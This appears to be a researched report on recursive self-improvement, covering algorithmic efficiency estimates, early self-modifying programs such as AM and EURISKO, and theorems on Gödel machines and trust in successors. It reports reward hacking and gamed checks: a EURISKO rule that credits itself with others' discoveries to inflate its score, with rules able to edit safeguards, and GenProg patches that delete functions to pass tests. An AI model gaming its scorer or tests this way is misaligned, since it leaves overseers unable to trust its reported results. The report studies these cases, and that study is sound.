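The ECI doesn't hold the hardware fixed, since newer models generally use more computing than older ones. But Epoch AI's data include models of similar size from different years. Meta's LLaMA-33B scored 107 in February 2023, and Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 142 in April 2026. They have about 33 billion and 31 billion weights, so they need roughly the same amount of memory. The newer model may take longer to answer, and its developer may have used far more computing to train it, but a computer with just enough memory for the older model can now run one that scores well above the original GPT-4.

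### How much of the gain comes from better methods

To separate methods from hardware, researchers usually look at training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when developers can reach the same capability with half the compute. Ho and colleagues estimated its growth with the equation

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

where *F* is training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods. They found *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within a family, Meta had used the same methods and data at several sizes, so compute should explain the differences. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* then rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

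The same figures give a split for AI like the one for linear programming. The best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, about 0.30 from better methods and the rest from larger training runs. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest runs grew about fivefold a year, which would add 0.27 units if *k* is right.

But *k* is the weak point. Two of the Llama families give yearly efficiency gains of 4-fold and 5-fold, while the third gives 20-fold. Ho and colleagues distrust the third figure but had no strong reason to leave it out, so their full range runs from 1-fold, meaning no improvement in methods, to 50-fold a year.

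Other researchers have used different data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects earlier estimates for image classifiers and language models, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks at the cost of running models. The highest figure here comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* and the lowest from Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. The table converts halving times into yearly factors:

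| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Training with the data and model size fixed | 1.6× |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Training image classifiers | 2.5× (1.4× to 8×) |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Training language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× (1.8× to 6×) |
| *The Price of Progress* | Running open models, after removing hardware price falls | about 3× |
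| Ho and colleagues | Training leading models | 6× (1× to 50×) |
| MIRI | Least training compute yet used to reach each capability level | 60× |

These sources disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI's estimate covers developers who match a capability that others have already reached. These developers know the capability is possible and can sometimes train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique known as distillation. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models. Gundlach's figure excludes gains from better training data, which most of the others include.

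Data could account for much of the gap. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. For a program trying to improve itself, finding better text to learn from is quite a different task from writing a better training method.

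Companies also keep useful methods to themselves. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that methods shared across the industry improved efficiency by a factor of 7.5, while compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold. But the compute needed to reach a given capability differed between developers by a factor of up to 61, which an estimate based only on shared methods would miss.

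Most of the growth in compute, the hardware side of the split, came from buying more chips rather than from the chip improvements that Moore's law describes. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that the amount of computing a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year, while spending on it has grown about 2.5-fold.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Ho and colleagues assume in their calculation that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, though they acknowledge this may be wrong. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small language models. They compared a modern transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an LSTM, the leading design before it.

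At an easy level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer. At a harder level, where both needed more compute, it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a ratio of about 77. Most other changes, such as better ways to adjust the weights during training, each saved less than half the compute, and the saving did not grow with scale. The gains also overlapped, so the changes together gave only the 7.9-fold gain above, rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

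Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the larger amounts of compute used in 2023 and estimated a total efficiency gain of about 3,360 times since the LSTM. They attribute 88% of this gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better way to divide compute between a larger model and more training text, both of which matter more at larger scales. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023. But for a training run about a million times smaller than those of 2023, the gain may have been only 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would give in ten years.

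This makes it harder to separate the contributions of hardware and software. In the linear programming example, new methods helped by the same factor on both computers. But if a new method helps by a factor of 8 on a small computer and 77 on a large one, the software's contribution depends on which computer is used for the comparison. It also depends on which old program is used. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of increasingly large models that all use the same version of the transformer. Compared with an LSTM, their efficiency advantage grows by 63% a year, even though nobody has invented anything new. Compared with a standard transformer, it stays at a factor of two.

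The exact figures are uncertain. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million weights, so the estimates for 2023 extrapolate far beyond what was tested. The researchers also did not test different training data and could not rule out a better way to scale LSTMs. Still, Josephson (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, using a survey and a model with 165 million weights. Three refinements that help at small scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5 times, compared with 10 to 50 times or more for the transformer at large scale.

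The amount of compute matters to any AI that has to improve itself on a fixed set of computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes a deliberately extreme model in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough compute to use them. According to the same work, an AI short of compute might instead find better ways to use small training runs. Josephson adds the difficulty that the most valuable methods may look useless in small tests. Tom Davidson has replied that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress has not slowed although few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson accepts the point but notes that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of powerful chips.

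Scarce hardware does not stop progress, however. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 31 million, on more powerful chips, to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. V3 scores higher on the ECI. But Josephson argues that DeepSeek's most important methods also work best at large scale, so its success doesn't show what a very small computer could do.

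Better hardware may also lead to discoveries that people credit to software. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*, Robin Hanson suggests that there may always be plenty of good ideas for algorithms, but that most take too much computing power to explore until computers improve. If so, some of the software gains in these comparisons would not have happened without better hardware, even though the new program runs well on the old machine.

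### Which software stayed the same

The claim that software's capability has stayed constant is roughly right for nearly half of the textbook problems, because exact methods for those problems have barely improved. It may also be right for much of what a word processor does. Compilers have made other programs faster, but only gradually.

The claim is wrong for linear and integer programming, for chess, and for the minority of textbook problems where a new method removed exponential growth. It is also wrong for language models, although it is uncertain how fast their methods improve. A language model can now do much more than a 2023 model with the same number of weights, and the transformer beats the LSTM even in small experiments with equal compute.

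People made nearly all of these gains. Knuth did not use a tree-searching program to find a better tree-searching method, and the solvers of 1988 did not write the solvers of 2003. A large improvement on fixed hardware shows that better software was possible, but not that the earlier software could have found it or that finding it made the next improvement easier.

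## Early programs that rewrote or improved themselves

Before language models, a few programs modified their own code or rules. The results ranged from a slightly faster compiler to two wins in a national games tournament. The gains generally tailed off, for reasons that differed between programs.

### A compiler that compiles itself

The simplest case is an optimising compiler written in the language it compiles, so it can compile its own source code. Suppose a copy built without optimisation takes 120 seconds to do this, and the optimised copy it produces takes 100 seconds. If the optimised copy then compiles the same source code, it applies the same optimisations, so the third copy is identical to the second. It also takes 100 seconds, as will every later copy.

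In *Recursion, Magic* (2008), Yudkowsky attributed this to a restriction on compilers. They may change how fast a program runs but not what it does, even when that program is the compiler itself.

Yudkowsky allowed one exception, a compiler that searches for optimisations until its time runs out. A faster copy would search further and find more. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and speedup is proportional to the amount of searching. The second pass searches 20% more, so the total speedup is 0.20 × 1.20, or 24%. The third brings it to 0.20 × 1.24, or 24.8%. Each addition is a fifth of the one before, so the total never passes 0.20 / (1 − 0.20), or 25%. Yudkowsky called the assumption of proportionality unrealistic, and it probably overstates the gains, because a search tends to find the easy optimisations first.

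In this example, the ratio of each gain to the previous one, which he called *k*, is one fifth. If *k* stays below 1 by some margin, the gains die away and the total has a ceiling, but this doesn't happen if *k* is 1 or more. One reader of the post mentioned profile-guided optimisation, a real technique that records how a program behaves in use and feeds that information back into the compiler so that it can optimise the parts that matter most. The reader described the resulting speedups as worthwhile but modest.

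### The argument from recursion

Yudkowsky expected a different result from a program that redesigns its own way of solving problems. A better way of thinking affects every later decision, including decisions about how to think, while a compiler's changes don't affect its decisions. He contrasted such a program with the computer mouse, which helps with some office work but doesn't improve its user's brain and can't design a better mouse. He suggested that the outcome might have been very different if each click had raised the IQ of the mouse's inventor, Douglas Engelbart, by one point.

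Robin Hanson cited Engelbart as a warning against this kind of argument in a 2008 blog debate, later republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). He described how Engelbart planned in 1962 to have a team build computer tools that would help it build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools don't seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AI minds would be any different.

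Yudkowsky replied that most of what people do with computers doesn't go back into making better computers. Hanson also asked why only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive, when many inventions have widened the range of things that people can change. They disagreed about the size of *k* for a mind that edits itself, and neither had measured it. According to a summary of Yudkowsky's *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), a process that is good at developing other processes should either stall or explode when applied to itself, and steady progress at a human pace is very unlikely. The argument doesn't establish in advance which of these will happen with a particular program. The best evidence he had was EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, which had stalled.

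### AM

EURISKO grew out of AM, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the mid-1970s to do simple mathematical research. As Lenat explained in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977), AM began with elementary ideas about sets and 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding and judging new ideas. It kept a list of possible tasks, such as generalising the idea of a prime number, with reasons for doing each, and used those reasons to choose the next one. In one hour it rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also arrived at the theorem that a whole number can be broken down into primes in only one way.

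AM defined each concept by a short test written in the programming language Lisp and made new concepts by editing the tests. For example, one test checked whether something was a set whose members were all sets. Replacing "set" with "list" gave a test for lists of lists, another sensible concept. But as AM built new concepts on old ones, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of edits then rarely produced anything useful. AM also could not write new heuristics to suit the new subjects.

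### Rules that change rules

Lenat's first remedy was to let AM's heuristics work on one another, as if they were mathematical concepts. He described the results as terrible in *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983). Each heuristic consisted of two blocks of Lisp, one for when to use it and one for what to do. Many blocks were more than a page long, and almost any edit made them useless or worse.

Douglas Lenat took about six years to find a better way of writing the rules down. In EURISKO, each rule was a record with dozens of named slots, such as a quick test of whether the rule might be relevant, an action that defines new concepts, and a score for how useful the rule had been. The average piece of code in a slot shrank from 60 lines to 3. Because every slot had a known purpose and format, a small change to its contents usually left something that made sense. Rules and mathematical concepts used the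 same kind of record, so any rule could operate on rules as well as concepts.

Lenat gave an example involving a heuristic called H12. EURISKO had another rule for generalising anything that had often worked, as H12 had, so it changed an "and" to an "or" in H12's quick test to make the test pass more often. The new version seemed relevant in more situations but proved useful in no more than the original. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. Most were too sweeping, so the program followed each one only some of the time and recorded how well it worked. Two survived, including one against ever replacing "and" with "or" in a rule's conditions.

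This fits the definition of recursive self-improvement, at least on a small scale, because a failed change led to a rule about how to make changes. Lenat had also stored EURISKO's main control loop in the same kind of record so that the program could rewrite it, but every attempt to do so caused bugs.

EURISKO could also change its own scorer. One of the first rules it wrote soon had a usefulness score of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. The rules could also have edited any safeguard he added, so he moved a small part of the program into protected code that they could not change.

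### The Traveller tournaments

EURISKO's best-known success was in *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game in which players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. The ships' designs largely determine who wins. Each ship has about 50 adjustable features with roughly ten values each, so about 10^50 designs are possible, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships.

Lenat entered 146 concepts from the rulebooks by hand and supplied a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, fought simulated battles lasting 2 to 30 minutes, and compared the winners with the losers. It turned the differences into design rules, which guided the next alterations. After 1,300 hours of computing, it had a fleet of 96 slow, heavily armoured ships with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, an opponent with 20 ships sank 15 of EURISKO's in the first exchange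 but lost 5. The opponent ran out of ships first, with about 45 of EURISKO's still afloat. The fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

Lenat acknowledged that most of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, which made the first hit harmless. Lenat saw nothing wrong with this, since the aim was to win the tournament, but it meant the program had learned little about real naval design.

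The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with a fleet of fast ships that had no armour. A heuristic from 1981, which favoured designs that were nearly but not quite extreme, quickly led to an almost defenceless ship that played a key part in the final. This is some of the best evidence that EURISKO's discoveries made later ones easier. But Lenat didn't report a run on the 1982 rules without the old heuristics, so nobody knows how much time they saved.

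Lenat made a comparison closer to this with a simulation of evolving animals. Mutations guided by rules led to rapid progress, while random ones led to almost none. The program had learned some of these rules from earlier generations, for instance that a change in one trait tended to help only if another trait changed too. The comparison was of the right kind, but Lenat gave no figures.

Every morning, after EURISKO had run overnight, Lenat deleted rules he thought wrong or undesirable and rewarded those he understood and liked. The rules improved from one day to the next, but Lenat helped score them throughout. He credited himself with 60% of the tournament win and the program with 40%, and thought that neither could have won without the other.

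EURISKO did less well in subjects that people had already explored thoroughly. In about 500 hours on elementary mathematics, it evaluated a thousand new concepts. Two hundred were interesting, and 11 of those were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful rule specific to the subject. When it edited its own Lisp code, it made occasional improvements and introduced many bugs.

### What other people could check

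Lenat at first credited AM's success to its heuristics. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, which he later wrote with the computer scientist John Seely Brown, gives much of the credit to Lisp. Lisp has mathematical foundations, so many useful mathematical ideas are very short Lisp programs, and small edits to one often produce another. If this is right, AM was searching among short programs in a language where good ideas happened to lie close together. Heuristics have no such natural fit with Lisp, so Lenat had to engineer one with EURISKO's elaborate slots.

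Few people could test this account, because Lenat kept EURISKO's code to himself. The tournaments publicly tested the fleets, and a games magazine printed the full design of the 1981 winner, but neither verified how the program had produced it. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a post on LessWrong, argued that a programmer could read Lenat and Brown's paper and still not know what the main loop looked like.

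*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* describes how White_Flame found both programs in November 2023, after Lenat's death that year. White_Flame looked up some filenames from Lenat's thesis and found the code in an archive of old Stanford files, where it had been behind a password during Lenat's lifetime. Another programmer, seveno4, has since published *EURISKO*, a version of the program that runs on a revived form of Interlisp, the Lisp dialect Lenat used.

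Programmers can now study how the rules and slots worked, which is better than relying on Lenat's papers. But seveno4 only gives instructions for starting the program and doesn't report reproducing any of its discoveries. Repeating the Traveller result would be harder still, because it depended on Lenat's daily choices. He also did those runs on Xerox machines, so the Stanford files may not match the version that won.

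### Evolved code

Other researchers left out the heuristics and relied on evolution. Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray began running Tierra, which started with a single program of 80 instructions that only copied itself in the memory of a simulated computer. The simulator occasionally altered an instruction at random, and when memory filled up, it deleted mostly the oldest programs. Parasites appeared that had only 45 instructions and no copying code of their own, so they used their neighbours' code to copy themselves. Other programs became resistant to them. Some programs also evolved to copy several instructions on each pass through a loop, a technique that human programmers use.

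No person chose which programs succeeded in Tierra, but its simulated computer rewarded only survival and copying. A program could therefore improve by copying itself faster with fewer instructions, without solving any other kind of problem. The programs also could not evolve a better way of producing variants of themselves, because the simulator supplied the mutations. Long runs eventually produced little that was new.

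Genetic improvement applies evolution to existing software. A search program copies, deletes or swaps lines of code, tests each altered version, keeps the best and repeats. In 2015 William Langdon and Mark Harman reported using this method on Bowtie2, a 50,000-line program for matching DNA sequences. They said the improved version was 70 times faster on average for one kind of data, with results at least as good.

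Repairing faults this way has proved more difficult, because a set of tests covers only part of what a program should do. In 2012 Claire Le Goues and colleagues reported that a system called GenProg had repaired 55 of 105 bugs. Three years later, Zichao Qi and colleagues examined its patches and judged that it had correctly fixed only two. Most of the patches amounted to removing a function. This also removes the function's errors, so the patch passes unless one of the tests covers that function.

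Yampolskiy expects evolutionary methods to make large gains early, while easy changes remain, and then fewer and smaller ones. He also thinks they are unlikely to replace a program's basic algorithm with a fundamentally more capable one. The improvement of Bowtie2 shows that the early gains can be very large. But a separate program searched for the changes to Bowtie2, and it was no better at searching afterwards.

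### Replacing parts of a running program

Programmers have usually made such changes before releasing the software. Richard Gabriel and Ron Goldman of Sun Microsystems wanted redesign to continue while people were using it. *Conscientious Software*, their paper, proposed programs that would carry their own source code and tests, look for faults and repair themselves. The code that does the work would be separate from the code that keeps the system running. To make the parts less brittle, they suggested borrowing Lanier's idea of letting components respond to an approximate match instead of requiring an exact one. The paper was only a proposal, and in the near term they still expected programs to send what they learned back to human developers.

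*Self-Designing Software* (Porter, Faulkner Rainford and Rodrigues Filho, 2025) describes a system that partly redesigns itself. It keeps several versions of a component, such as different ways of storing data, and can swap them without stopping the program. It tries them to learn which one scores best in its current surroundings. The best version for a server in a data centre may be a poor one for a Raspberry Pi, a very small and cheap computer.

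The system can also add new components to its pool. It records short sequences of function calls from the running program, replays them offline, and uses genetic improvement to search for a component that handles them faster. If it finds one, it adds it to the pool, which gives later searches more code to draw on. One improvement can therefore help a little with the next. However, people still define the measure of success, and a faster component speeds up the program's ordinary work rather than the search for better components.

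### Why the gains stopped

Each of these programs had some part that it could not improve. The compiler could not change its own decisions, AM could not write heuristics, and Tierra and genetic improvement had a fixed way of making changes and a fixed standard for keeping them. EURISKO had the fewest restrictions, and it went wrong in the parts that the other programs could not change. Edits to its control loop caused bugs, and its editable scorer let a useless rule rank highest. Lenat responded by locking some of the code and doing much of the judging himself.

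Opinions differ on what EURISKO would have needed to continue. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, the abstract knowledge that lets a person skip most of a search, and pointed out that it had never been close to human intelligence. Lenat came to believe that programs needed far more everyday knowledge and spent decades on Cyc, a huge collection of hand-entered facts, which White_Flame says he first intended as an assistant for EURISKO. Haase (1987) argued in *Discovery Systems* that discovery halts when new concepts can't serve as a basis for further ones. AM's half-page definitions are a clear example. These explanations are compatible, but only the one about how concepts are represented has much evidence, since EURISKO began to produce good rules once Lenat had broken the rules into smaller pieces.

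A handful of stalled programs is too little evidence to dismiss sustained self-improvement as the "bootstrap fallacy", as some critics do, especially since some of those programs had very limited resources. According to the thesis passage in white-flame's *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, AM ran on a machine with 256k words of main memory, and the Lisp system took up 140k of that. More memory would have let AM keep longer definitions, but it would not have made them easier to edit.

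## What has been proved about programs that rewrite themselves

EURISKO's rules could change its scorer, so Lenat had to lock part of the code. Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) proposed a different safeguard, in which a program may rewrite any of its own software, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. Nobody has built a practical version, but the design is precise enough to check whether the theorems that critics have cited against self-improvement apply to it.

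### How a Gödel machine works

Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine receives rewards from outside, and its utility is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life. It works like this:

1. The programmer supplies two programs that share the computer's time. One deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The other searches for proofs.
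2. The programmer also supplies axioms, which are statements that the machine takes to be true. They describe how each instruction changes the computer's memory, what each action costs, how the environment may respond, how to calculate utility, and what the initial code is.
3. The proof searcher tries out many small programs, each of which can write a possible rewrite and a proof about it. They can extend a proof only with an axiom, a valid step of logic or an observation of the computer's own memory, so they cannot produce an invalid proof.
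4. The search continues until a proof ends in the statement *u*(switch at *t*) > *u*(do not switch at *t*), where *u* is utility and *t* is a time slightly in the future.
5. If *t* has not already passed, the machine waits for it and then runs the rewrite. This can replace everything, including the proof searcher, except what the hardware controls, such as the clock and the incoming data.

The fourth step doesn't always require calculating the two utilities. For example, the machine may be able to prove that making one of its subroutines twice as fast is worth the time the rewrite takes, without knowing how much reward the change will bring. Because rewards arrive as incoming data, the machine can't simply assign itself a high reward.

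### The optimality theorem

Schmidhuber proved that every rewrite the machine makes in this way is "globally optimal", meaning that making it now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find another one. If the machine doesn't switch, it goes on searching, so the utility of not switching includes any better rewrites it would find later. A proof that switching is better therefore accounts for those rewrites, and also for whatever the new program will do to itself afterwards, because utility covers the rest of the machine's life.

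The theorem doesn't rule out a much better rewrite that the searcher would never find, or would find too late. It also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

The theorem assumes that someone can write the utility function formally and that the axioms are consistent, meaning they never lead to a contradiction. In practice, the axioms also have to be true. Consistent axioms can still describe the memory chips or the customers wrongly, and the machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite was good.

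If switching today and switching tomorrow would be equally good, the machine also can't prove that today is better. Yampolskiy lists this among the obstacles to self-improvement, because a program might put off a change for ever. Schmidhuber offers an alternative in which the machine only has to prove that switching is at least as good as carrying on, but this also allows rewrites that achieve nothing.

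The theorem is about reward rather than capability. Schmidhuber points out that in some dull environments, the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action as fast as possible, forever. The machine may then delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This counts as an improvement by the machine's measure of reward, but without the proof searcher it will make no further improvements.

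### Why nobody has built one

Yampolskiy describes this kind of search as optimal in theory but computationally infeasible. The proof searcher divides its time among small programs according to probabilities set in advance. In the simplest version, each extra instruction divides a program's probability by a fixed number. Suppose there are 16 possible instructions and the shortest useful program is 20 instructions long. Its probability is 1 in 16^20, so the searcher may take about 1.2 × 10^24 steps to reach it, or about 38 million years at a billion steps a second.

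Schmidhuber proved that the search is slower than the best proof-writing program by at most a constant factor, which doesn't grow as the proofs get harder. In this example the factor is about 10^24. He expected the machine to reduce such factors by rewriting its own searcher, but it has to find the first rewrite using the slow searcher. A programmer could help by giving useful proof methods a high probability from the start, though much of the knowledge would then come from the programmer.

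The axioms may be an even bigger problem. Engineers can describe a processor exactly, but a language model would need axioms about next month's users to prove that new weights would give them better answers. Schmidhuber replies that scientists already state such assumptions formally when they write papers, and that the axioms can include probabilities. But assumptions weak enough to be safe may not be enough to prove that any particular rewrite is worthwhile, and stronger ones may be false.

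Recent systems named after the Gödel machine use tests instead of proofs. They include the Darwin Gödel Machine and a design that Schmidhuber helped to develop. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos and colleagues, presents that design as an approximation of the optimal machine.

### Rice's theorem and the perfect scorer

In 1953 Henry Rice proved that no general procedure can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Yampolskiy applies this to self-improvement, because a program that searches arbitrary code for a more intelligent successor has to test the candidates it finds.

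*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows that an automatic scorer that must accept or reject every proposed update cannot always be right. Suppose that a program is good if it outputs 1 and bad otherwise, and that the current program outputs 0. A proposed replacement runs a copy of the scorer on itself, then outputs 0 if the scorer accepts it and 1 if the scorer rejects it. The scorer must therefore either accept a program that is no improvement or reject one that is.

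Adding randomness doesn't help if the scorer still has to be right at least two-thirds of the time on every proposal. Hiding the scorer makes the troublesome program harder to write, but the program still exists. The theorem doesn't cover scorers that consult a person.

No automatic scorer can reach a decision on every update, across all possible programs, without accepting some bad updates or rejecting some good ones. Avoiding just one of these errors is easy, since a scorer that rejects everything never accepts a bad update. A Gödel machine does better because it accepts the rewrites it can prove are good. Moser and colleagues show that, in their general setting, any such machine must miss infinitely many real improvements, so it is overcautious but can still improve.

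People and machines can also prove things about particular programs despite Rice's theorem. Computer scientists can prove that merge sort sorts every list, although no procedure can decide whether any given program does. Schmidhuber adds that the theorem concerns behaviour over infinitely many inputs, while a real machine handles a limited number of events in its lifetime. Yampolskiy accepts that programs designed for a specific purpose avoid the problem.

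Real developers usually test a limited number of candidates under a time limit. Moser and colleagues proved that a scorer can then find an improvement whenever the list contains one. The self-referring program no longer works, because it would have to run the whole test inside its own time limit. But this guarantee only covers the timed score. They give a series of updates in which each version has a better timed score than the last and a worse true score. With ten tasks, it looks like this:

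| Version | Right in time | Right but too slow | Wrong | Timed score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1st update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2nd update | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 5th update | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one task faster and breaks another that the original program would have solved slowly. This can happen without any cheating. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the test with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss.

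### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

Proofs are difficult for a different reason when a program builds a successor that will go on making decisions. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes an agent that creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. The question is how the first agent can be sure that later ones will keep its goals.

Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and its successor will follow the same rule using the same axioms. The agent can't check all of the successor's actions in advance, since a more capable successor will think of actions that the agent hasn't. It would like to reason as follows:

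1. The successor will act only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever these axioms prove is true.
3. So the successor's actions will be safe.

The second step is the problem. In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb proved that if a formal system can prove "if *X* is provable in this system, then *X* is true", it can already prove *X*. A system that could prove this for every *X* would therefore prove everything, including falsehoods. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the consequences for self-modifying programs in a 2013 paper on tiling agents, and called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle.

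It probably affects some of a Gödel machine's rewrites, such as a new proof searcher whose value depends on the rewrites it will make later. It does not affect rewrites that the machine can check directly, such as a faster sorting routine that always returns the same list as the old one.

One way round the obstacle is to give the successor weaker axioms, because a strong system can prove that a weaker one is reliable. But then each generation can prove less than its parent, which works against the aim of building a more capable machine. Another way is to stop requiring certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't show that such agents would keep their goals. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some basic results about keeping goals, for agents that choose whatever has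 the highest expected utility.

An agent can also test its successor and keep it if it does well. This avoids the second step, although the tests may be wrong in the ways described above. Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about its successor, but a successor can be perfectly reliable even if no one has proved it.

### How much information a closed program can gain

Some critics argue that a program can't get more out of itself than its programmers put in. This is almost exactly right if "more" means more algorithmic information. The algorithmic information in a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million zeros contain very little, because a short program can print them.

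Now take a program that rewrites itself repeatedly, with no outside data and no source of randomness. To reproduce its *n*th version, one needs only the original code and the number *n*, because one can run the original until it reaches that version. If *p* is the original, *p*ₙ is the *n*th version and *K* is algorithmic information in bits, then

*K*(*p*ₙ) ≤ *K*(*p*) + log₂ *n* + 2 log₂ log₂ *n* + *c*

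Here *c* is a constant, and the two terms with logarithms together give the number of bits needed to write down *n* so that a computer can tell where the number ends. After a billion rewrites, they add up to about 40 bits, or 5 bytes. Yampolskiy reports a similar logarithmic bound by Matt Mahoney, and takes it to mean that such a program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

That conclusion doesn't follow if knowledge includes skill. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and went on to beat Stockfish. Suppose somebody ran a similar program on one computer with a fixed list of pseudo-random numbers. The trained network would have millions of weights, but anyone could regenerate them from the starting code and the number of steps. The champion would therefore contain only a few bytes more algorithmic information than the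 beginner. Algorithmic information doesn't measure how long the shortest program takes to run, and most of the champion's gain is in speed.

The same confusion undermines an argument that Yampolskiy presents as a possible proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. The argument supposes that a program can't solve a problem, then rewrites itself so that it can. Because the rewriting was part of how the program solved the problem, the argument concludes that it could solve the problem all along, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning would imply that people can't learn new skills. The error is that "can't solve" means "can't solve as it stands, in the time available" at the start of the argument and "could never solve" at the end.

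Yampolskiy also suggests that a program may be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand its own brain, and that a complete model of itself would fill its memory. This might well stop a program from predicting everything it will do. But a program's source code can be far smaller than the memory it uses, and a program doesn't have to simulate all of itself to speed up one subroutine.

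The bound also applies only to closed programs, which take in no outside data. A program that reads a gigabyte of text can gain up to 8 billion bits of information, compared with the 40 bits it could gain from a billion rewrites on its own. Language models and agents depend on outside data, so few real systems are closed.

### What self-revision adds to a fixed set of resources

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, tracks outside help differently. The theory starts from a resource *A*, anything the agent can consult for answers, such as a database. 𝒞(*A*) is the set of all yes-or-no tasks that some program with access to *A* could solve, given unlimited time and memory. The agent's state includes its solver, data, scorer and improver, and the agent may rewrite any of them.

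An agent that rewrites itself can never solve a task outside 𝒞(*A*), the set of tasks that fixed programs using *A* can solve. Each rewrite is itself a computation that uses *A*, so a single fixed program using *A* could simulate all the rewrites and return the same answers. Self-improvement therefore can't produce a program that decides, for every program using *A*, whether that program eventually stops.

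This limit has little to do with practical progress. Lu gives the example of an agent that solves a task slowly and stores each answer in a table. As the table grows, the agent can answer more questions quickly, but it never leaves 𝒞(*A*).

A fixed base model adds nothing to 𝒞(*A*) either. Suppose the weights don't change, a fixed rule selects each word, and each answer has a time limit. An ordinary program can then calculate every answer the model will give, so the agent could in principle do without the model. The same is true of a pocket calculator, so this doesn't measure how useful the model is.

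Outside feedback is a further resource, *E*, and an agent that receives it can solve only tasks that are solvable with *A* and *E* together. A finite set of training examples doesn't enlarge the set of solvable tasks, because a programmer could have written the examples into the code. But the agent may need the examples to find out which of its possible programs is right. If two situations look identical to an agent but require different answers, it can't work out which one it is in by thinking, though a single message from outside may be enough.

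Lu's main theorem shows how much feedback an agent needs in one simple case. Suppose a teacher answers questions about numbers using a hidden rule. The answer is yes if certain of a number's last three binary digits include an odd number of ones, and no otherwise. The agent knows this, but it doesn't know which digits count. It asks about 3, 5 and 6, which are 011, 101 and 110 in binary, and the teacher answers no, yes and yes. These answers fit a rule that uses the last two digits, but they also fit a rule that uses only the first of the three. Asking about 6 didn't help, because the answers for 3 and 5 already determined the answer for 6. If the agent had asked about 1 instead, it would have known the rule and no longer needed the teacher.

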